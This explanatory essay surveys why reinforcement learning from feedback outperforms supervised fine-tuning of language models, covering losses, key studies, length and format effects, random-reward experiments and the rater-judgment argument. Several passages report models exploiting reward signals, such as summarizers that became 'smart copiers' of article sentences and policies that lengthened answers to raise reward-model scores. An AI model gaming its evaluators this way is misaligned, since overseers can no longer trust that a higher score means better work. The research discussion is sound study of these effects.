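# Why reinforcement learning from feedback beats supervised fine-tuning: the rival explanations

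## The two training methods and what differs between them

A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Given an instruction, it may well produce more instructions of the same kind, because people also write lists of instructions. A later stage, post-training, makes the model respond to requests.

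Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or a stronger model write responses, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes the responses, people pick the ones they think are better, and training makes similar responses more likely. Developers usually apply RLHF to a model that has already gone through SFT, so an "RLHF model" has normally had both.

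Models trained with RLHF usually outperform models trained with SFT alone. In one well-known case, an RLHF model beat a supervised model ten times its size. Researchers disagree about why. A popular explanation is that people judge responses better than they write them, so their choices contain information that their demonstrations lack. This may well be right, but the two methods also differ in many other ways, several of which could produce an advantage even if people wrote as well as they judge.

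### The losses

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

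In words: make each token of the demonstration more probable, given the prompt and the demonstration's own earlier tokens.

RLHF needs a way to turn people's choices into numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard version, which starts from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. If $y_w$ is the response a rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over, then

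$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each response has a hidden score $r^*$, and the gap between two scores determines how often raters choose the higher-scoring response. They choose each response half the time when the gap is 0, and the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate them. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a whole response. Its loss is

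$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

which falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one. Only differences matter here. Adding the same constant to every response's score changes nothing.

The policy then trains on the objective

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

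that is, write responses that score well without drifting far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures the drift and $\beta$ sets its price. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on text fairly similar to the text it trained on. Note where $y$ comes from. In the SFT loss it comes from a fixed dataset; here it comes from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training.

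Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three algorithms that come up throughout the literature. It samples responses from the current policy and uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. It then raises or lowers the probability of each token depending on whether the result beat that estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes in a single update.

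Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, and a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, since a response's weight depends entirely on how its reward compares with the rest of the group.

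Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model and samples nothing during training. Rafailov and colleagues score a response by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference policy does:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

They then put this score in the place of the reward in the reward-model loss, so that fitting the comparisons trains the policy directly:

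$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

### The results that raised the question

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this pipeline to train a 774-million-parameter model to summarize, with 60,000 human choices among sets of four summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to those of SFT models and even to the human-written reference summaries, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The trained models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", perhaps because some raters treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy.

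Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took much more care over the raters. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and checked their judgments against the researchers' own on a sample of comparisons. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The task was to summarize Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. The supervised data were 123,169 posts, each with its author's own summary, and about 5% of these were held out. The feedback data were 64,832 comparisons.

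Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times that size. At 6.7 billion parameters, 45% of the RLHF model's summaries scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality, against 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the references. The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. After the correction for length, the RLHF model still beat the references about 65% of the time.

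*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from one task to general requests. The InstructGPT models started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts and ranked between four and nine model responses for each of 33,207 prompts. Each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs, so the reward model trained on between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. PPO then used another 31,144 prompts, without any human-written responses or labels.

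Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. The more relevant comparison here is with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. Raters who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

### What changes between an SFT run and an RLHF run

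Other things changed along with the kind of label, so the 73.4% can't be taken as a measure of how much better people judge than write. The table lists these changes and the explanation each could support.

| What differs | SFT on demonstrations | RLHF | Explanation it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | People: Reddit posters for the summaries, contractors for InstructGPT | Mostly the model | A model may learn more easily from text it could have written |
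| Type of label | A response to copy | A choice among responses | Raters judge better than they write |
| Number of labels | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT | 33,207 rankings, or at least 200,000 pairs | Comparisons are cheaper, so there are more of them |
| Source of samples | A fixed dataset | The current policy, throughout the run | Training covers the model's own habits and mistakes |
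| Use of bad answers | None | Updates lower their probability | Knowing what to avoid helps |
| Unit that is scored | Each token | The whole response | The score reflects what matters about a response |
| Reward model | None | Scores new responses without further human labor | Reward models may generalize better than policies |
| Prompts | 11% from customers for InstructGPT | 80% from customers for the rankings, 100% for PPO | The gain has nothing to do with feedback |

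Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers, but only 1,430 of the 12,725 demonstration prompts came from customers; contractors wrote the rest. The RLHF stage therefore also added tens of thousands of prompts that resembled the test prompts. It used more computation too, about 60 petaflop/s-days at the largest model size, compared with 4.9 for SFT. However, the team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score, which gave the baseline some benefit from the comparison data.

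In the summarization study, Reddit posters wrote the demonstrations, and trained, paid raters made the comparisons. The comparisons could be better than the demonstrations because people judge summaries better than they write them, or only because the raters were more careful than the posters. The study does not measure how well the same person writes and judges summaries.

Comparing SFT with RLHF can't show which of the eight differences in the table produce RLHF's advantage. Each difference can be present or absent, which gives 256 combinations, though some are impossible (a method can't push down bad answers without a label that marks them as bad). An SFT-against-RLHF experiment measures only two combinations, one with all eight differences absent and one with all eight present. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.0. That whole gap could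 come from raters judging answers better than they write them. Or raters might judge no better than they write, with the customer prompts contributing 0.4 and training on the model's own samples contributing 0.6. Both explanations predict a 73.4% win rate, so adding raters or test prompts would not distinguish them.

The differences between the methods may also interact. A reward model that can score unlimited new responses is of little use if the policy never produces any. In that case, neither the reward model nor the fresh samples contribute on their own, and there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them.

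Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in an appendix. They wrote that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuned on those, but they left it out because of the cost. That baseline would have equalized only the labor, and most of the other differences in the table would have remained. Ouyang and colleagues also left a simpler option for later, which was to imitate a subset of the comparison data.

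### Four contrasts under one name

"Reinforcement learning beats SFT" can refer to at least four different experiments. They hold different things fixed, so applying evidence from one to another requires an argument.

All three studies described above compare RLHF with SFT on demonstrations. Every row of the table can change at once between the two methods, so the comparison measures the size of RLHF's total advantage but doesn't identify its causes.

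A more informative baseline is SFT on preferred responses, which trains the model to imitate the responses that raters chose. Both methods then use model-written text, the same prompts and the same raters' choices. If RLHF still does better, its remaining advantage must come from its use of bad answers, fresh samples, whole-response scoring or the reward model, though the experiment cannot show which. If SFT does as well, those four differences add little, and RLHF's original advantage came from the raters' choices or from the change in text and prompts. A weakness of this baseline is that when both responses in a pair are poor, the model still learns to imitate the better one.

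In a paper on DPO, "SFT" may mean training a model to imitate the preferred responses in a comparison dataset, without any human demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues make their reference policy this way when the SFT model that produced a public comparison dataset is unavailable.

Comparing RLHF with offline DPO holds far more fixed. Both methods can use the same comparisons and the same reference policy, and both score whole responses. Both also learn from bad answers, which DPO does by raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's substitution can express any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can, so in theory both methods have the same optimal policy. A measured difference then points to RLHF's fresh samples, to the separate reward model that scores them, or to differences in how well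 each optimizer works. This comparison cannot show whether people judge better than they write, because both methods rely equally on their judgments.

Verifier-based reinforcement learning against SFT on filtered samples takes human raters out altogether. A verifier is anything that scores a finished response, and in mathematics it is often a program that checks the final answer. The baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeps the model's correct samples and imitates them. *DeepSeekMath* writes this method, SFT and GRPO as one gradient:

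$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}c(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

The methods differ in where the data $\mathcal{D}$ come from and in the coefficient $c$. For SFT, $c$ is always 1. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. For GRPO, it can be negative.

This lets an experimenter change one thing at a time, or nearly. In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on correct samples from its current version did about as well early on as one trained on correct samples from the original SFT model, and clearly better later. The checking rule and the coefficient were the same for both, so the comparison isolates the effect of fresh samples. GRPO did better still, but it both added negative coefficients and replaced the right-or-wrong rule with a trained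 reward model, so its further gain can't be credited to either change alone.

Later recipes allow a cleaner test. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned directly by a verifier. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also rewards only correctness, drops the KL penalty, and discards any group whose samples are all right or all wrong, since such a group has no differences in reward to learn from. GRPO of this kind would differ from fine-tuning on fresh correct samples, selected by the same verifier, mainly in how it weights responses, including the wrong ones.

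When a program judges the answers, as it can in mathematics, people's skill at judging cannot explain why reinforcement learning beats SFT on filtered samples. A large advantage there would show that other causes can be strong, but not that they were strong in InstructGPT, where people were the judges and the tasks were mostly open-ended writing.

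## Gains that do not come from the content of the feedback

Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning might remain even if the feedback contained no information about which answers were good. For example, training might make answers longer, and judges may simply prefer longer answers. Training might also make a model give its most common answer more consistently, which raises the score if that answer is usually right. Researchers have to measure gains like these before they can attribute the rest to raters' judgment or another useful property of the feedback.

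### Length and format

Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of their gap between RLHF and SFT to length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger share. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and machine-made dialogue pairs (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

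"A Long Way to Go" separates the effect of length from other effects by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing SFT and PPO answers within each bucket. On WebGPT, the gain within buckets was 2% of the total gain in reward. Nearly all of the rest came from moving to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. The gain within buckets was larger on Stack, probably because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

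They then threw out the reward model and used a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 64% against 63% on RLCD and 59% against 58% on Stack.

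The judges do not seem to have simply rewarded length. The length-trained WebGPT model averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than the SFT model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty also produced longer answers and a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to write more descriptively to reach the target length. If so, PPO improved the answers in a way the judges noticed, even though the reward contained no information about quality.

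The reward models were also weak. The one for WebGPT agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced its training data for length, agreement fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A policy can learn more than length from a better reward model, so we should not apply the 2% figure to InstructGPT.

Evaluations can correct for judges' preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then uses the regression to estimate the win rate with length held equal. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena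 from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a benchmark in which people vote between answers from anonymous models. The correction also made it harder for a system to raise its AlpacaEval score by writing more.

A claim that RLHF beats SFT on open-ended writing therefore needs a length-matched evaluation. Matching lengths can overcorrect, since some long answers are better because they contain more. It also can't detect the kind of improvement that Singhal and colleagues got from a length-only reward, so a training run with that reward is worth adding.

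In mathematics, format can have a similar effect. The checking program usually looks for the final answer inside a box and marks a correct answer anywhere else as wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, to produce a non-empty box, whatever was in it. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

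The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's standard chat template made the untrained model considerably worse, since its pretraining had not included that template. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt.

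Two controls would address this: a training run that rewards only the format, and a baseline that gives the original model the best available prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly ask that a model trained by reinforcement learning at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Sharpening

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the right answer to 64%, without using any information about which answer is right. If a wrong answer had started at 40% and the right one at 15%, the same operation would have cut the right one to 9%.

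Sharpening means concentrating probability on answers that the model already gives. The sharpening in this example is blind, but a verifier can also pick out the answers that should gain probability. The feedback then matters, though the model may still not learn to do anything new.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample solves a given problem with probability $p$, then

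$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

for that problem. Take a base model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0. Average pass@1 goes from 16% to 45%, so the trained model looks much better. At $k=256$, however, the base model almost always solves both problems, and the trained model only ever solves one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models caught up as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from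 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A base model given hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same for code, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test.

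They also tested SFT on demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. This raised the pass@k curve at every $k$, which reinforcement learning did not do. The comparison is weak evidence about SFT on human demonstrations that are no better than the model's own best answers.

Wu and colleagues report evidence against Yue and colleagues' view. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps, with a reward based on how close the answer was to the correct one. The trained model's average reward exceeded the best of 16 samples from the original model. This is hard to explain as sharpening among those samples, though 16 is few compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed the best-of-16 baseline. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also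 disagrees with Yue and colleagues, for training that follows a curriculum.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result, so it shouldn't be read as a permanent limit on reinforcement learning. But it does mean that a gain in pass@1 alone can't show that a model has learned to solve new problems. Experimenters need to report the whole pass@$k$ curve for both models, up to a large $k$. Even if the curve is flat at large $k$, the gain in pass@1 still has value, because most users ask only once.

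### Rewards that contain no information

The most direct way to find out how much the feedback's content matters is to remove it. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Their German–English system initially scored 30.31 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 30.73 when the reward was BLEU and to 30.72 when every output received a reward of 1.

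A constant reward raises the probability of whatever the model samples. Over infinitely many samples these increases would cancel out, but real training draws only a few samples in each context, mostly tokens that were already likely, so the distribution becomes more peaked. Choshen and colleagues also simulated the choice of a single token with an informative reward. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable one only if it had started in second place. The gain in BLEU was tiny, though, and we can't tell from the experiment whether larger gains have the same cause.

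Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. A constant reward would have changed nothing, because GRPO weights each response relative to its group's average. With the random rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

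Part of the change was in the model's style of reasoning. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than its answers in plain language. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Without any training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

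It is less clear why rewards assigned by coin toss should favor code. Shao and colleagues point to PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO also uses. When a token's probability rises more than 20% above its old value, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so on average the probability falls back. When it drops more than 20% below, the opposite happens. A token that starts at 85% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so it can only get the upward correction. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely.

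Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and disagree. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had seen gains with clipping but not in their main runs without it, although accuracy in their other unclipped runs rose or fell by chance. Because results vary this much, a single run with or without clipping is weak evidence.

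Chen and colleagues instead argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training signal. Their formula for the expected loss of signal is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, where $n_c$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct. With 16 samples, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so a small loss isn't specific to strong models. The formula might explain why random rewards do little harm, but not why they help.

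### Contamination, and the models that did not improve

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. If a model has memorized the answers, making its most likely outputs more likely will recover some of them. On the freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

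Memorized test problems probably account for much of the Qwen result, but they can't account for every case. Chen and colleagues got gains from random rewards on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but this is weak evidence against contamination because they report that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, training saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. At one checkpoint, shortly after the training data changed from general web text to a more curated mixture, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, though four of those runs produced nearly all of the gain.

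In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 random-reward runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever got above 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained any mathematics, so the successful runs can't have learned any from the questions. They may have learned to apply existing skills more reliably, or just to answer in the requested form.

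The results differ greatly between models:

| Model | Test | Effect of random rewards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | +21.4 points | Shao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fresh arithmetic | Unstable, no reliable gain | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models | MATH-500 | Mostly flat or worse | Shao and colleagues |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | Gain, but one unclipped run later collapsed | Chen and colleagues |
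| OLMo 2 7B, late pretraining | Synthetic arithmetic | +4.3 points on average | Mao and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B, 12 later checkpoints | Synthetic arithmetic | Averages from −11.8 to +26.8 points | Mao and colleagues |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Synthetic arithmetic | Weak | Mao and colleagues |

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the cause of these gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Experimenters can control for the gains without knowing their cause by adding a random-reward arm with the same prompts and number of updates, which shows how much improvement occurs without useful feedback. This control needs several runs, more than one model family, and test problems written after the model's training data was collected. An October 2026 comparison involving GRPO included both random-reward and format-only arms.

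Subtracting the gain from random rewards can change the result a lot or very little. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points beyond what random rewards achieved. For OLMo 2 in late pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3, so nearly all of the gain depended on knowing which answers were right. The subtraction is rough, because the gains that random rewards produced might have come about differently under correct rewards. The original RLHF studies of summarization and instruction-following had no random-reward arm, so nobody can do the same subtraction for them.

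## Raters judge better than they write

When reinforcement learning's advantage depends on the content of the feedback, the usual explanation is that people can recognize better answers than they would write themselves. A model that imitates their demonstrations can become only about as good as they are at writing answers. Their comparisons therefore set a higher standard for the model than their demonstrations do.

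*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, makes a well-known version of this argument. Many of the team initially preferred supervised data but changed their minds during the project. The team writes that a supervised model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators", but that raters who compare two answers can give useful feedback "beyond their own writing competencies", much as people who can't paint can still criticize paintings. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the explanation but credits it to the Llama 2 team, so it adds no independent evidence.

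The Llama 2 team also makes a more modest claim. Annotators vary widely in how well they write, and a supervised model learns from their worst answers as well as their best. They disagree less when they compare answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. The team illustrates this with a plot in which the worst answers gradually disappear across model versions. This could happen even if no rater could recognize an answer better than their own.

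In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then ran OpenAI's alignment team, defends the general principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". Most computer scientists believe that the solutions to many problems are easier to check than to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. By Leike's figures, a paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to produce and perhaps 12 to review, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

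That 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accept a quarter of submissions at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, since they can share the same blind spots. More importantly, most of Leike's examples show that judging takes less effort than writing, or that spectators can judge experts. This explanation of RLHF's advantage requires that the same person, given enough time for both, judge to a higher standard than they write. Whether people do so may depend on the task, because good answers are easier to recognize in some tasks than in others (the generation–verification gap).

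Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than checking whether someone forged it. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is full of bad ones. Evaluation also gets harder when the author tries to deceive the evaluator, or when a reviewer has to find a hidden flaw in code without running it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Leike limited the principle to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

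### How good a judge has to be

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we sample two answers, the better one has an average quality of $1/\sqrt{\pi}\approx0.564$ and the worse one an average of −0.564. A judge who picks the better answer with probability $p$ therefore gains, on average,

$$0.564\,p-0.564\,(1-p)=(2p-1)\times0.564.$$

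At $p=0.75$, the gain is 0.28. Suppose a demonstrator's answers have an average quality of $d$, so that perfect imitation gains $d$. One round of comparisons beats imitation when $d$ is below 0.28. If the demonstrator's answers vary in quality as much as the model's, $d=0.28$ means that a perfect judge would prefer the demonstration to a random model answer 58% of the time.

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. Real judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the worse answer is only slightly worse. A judge who perceives each answer's quality with random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, still picks the better answer 75% of the time, but the average gain is 0.40.

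Comparisons can beat imitation even if the rater can't recognize anything better than their own writing. Take a rater who always writes answers of quality 0, the model's average, and who can't tell apart two answers that are both better than that. Imitating this rater gains nothing. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are above 0 and the rater has to guess, which costs 0.33 on average compared with picking the better one. In all other pairs, the rater chooses correctly. The gain is

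$$0.564-0.25\times0.33\approx0.48.$$

The rater has improved the model by almost half a standard deviation just by rejecting answers worse than their own. So if comparisons work better than demonstrations, that doesn't prove that people judge better than they write.

The comparison also depends on how good the model already is. As it improves, the demonstrator's lead shrinks, and $d$ eventually becomes negative. Feedback from the same raters could therefore be less useful than demonstrations early in a model's development and more useful later, even if the raters get no better at judging. The rater in the example would eventually stop being useful, because almost all of the model's answers would be above 0 and the rater would have to guess between them. A rater who really judges better than they write could remain useful. Evidence of that advantage would be people choosing well between two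 answers that are both better than what they would have written.

### When the same people write and compare

In the Reddit summarization study, different people wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the same trained labelers did both. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to summarize short passages of novels, then to summarize the summaries until they had covered the whole book. The researchers asked the labelers to judge each summary relative to its length, and found that length had no significant effect on quality.

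They compared the two methods on passages of about 600 tokens, using models with 6 billion parameters. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and then on 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons also took the labelers less time. The results on quality are what the calculation above would predict if further demonstrations add less and less as the model approaches the labelers' level. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labelers' judgment, since the reinforcement learning runs also used a reward model, the model's own samples and bad answers.

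The results for whole books fit the popular explanation less well. Labelers read 40 recent books, wrote summaries of them, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. The human summaries were much better than the models' on average, but the 175-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning still clearly beat the imitation model of the same size. The imitation model was far below the limit that the demonstrators' writing supposedly sets, so reinforcement learning can't have helped by raising that limit. This evidence is not decisive, because the labelers made their training comparisons on passages and partial summaries, where the models may have been much closer to human level.

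In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser. They hired 56 contractors, who supplied about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons under very similar criteria. The best system sampled 64 answers from an imitation model and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

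Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone shouldn't get above 50%. They added that imitation might still exceed 50% "by producing a less noisy policy". If demonstrators make different occasional mistakes, a model that learns what they usually do can avoid many of those mistakes, and so do better than the average demonstration.

In practice, the WebGPT imitation model probably fell well short of the demonstrators. The best-of-64 system beat the imitation model 68% of the time, and a model trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) beat it 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the imitation model would win about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators' answers, and the PPO model about 45%. These estimates are rough because they assume that raters' preferences are consistent across different pairs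 of systems. If they are right, the PPO model did not reach the demonstrators' level, and only the best-of-64 system surpassed them.

The 56% result is better evidence that people can recognize answers that are better than the demonstrators' average. It still doesn't show that raters can recognize answers that are better than their own, because a careful rater may notice that the system's answer beats someone else's hurried one. A direct test would have each person write an answer, then choose between two others that are both better by an independent standard. Neither the book study nor WebGPT included such a test.

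Raters may also prefer a model's answer to a human-written one for bad reasons, as they may have done with the "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues trained. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired raters 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. They warned that testing a model with the same raters who trained it is "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has learned what those raters choose.

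### When AI models write and compare

Replacing people with AI models makes it easier to separate writing from judging, because an experimenter can assign either job to any model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) used a teacher model to write answers for SFT and a critic model to pick the better of two answers. Public datasets often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. An improvement from the critic's feedback could therefore have come from using a stronger model.

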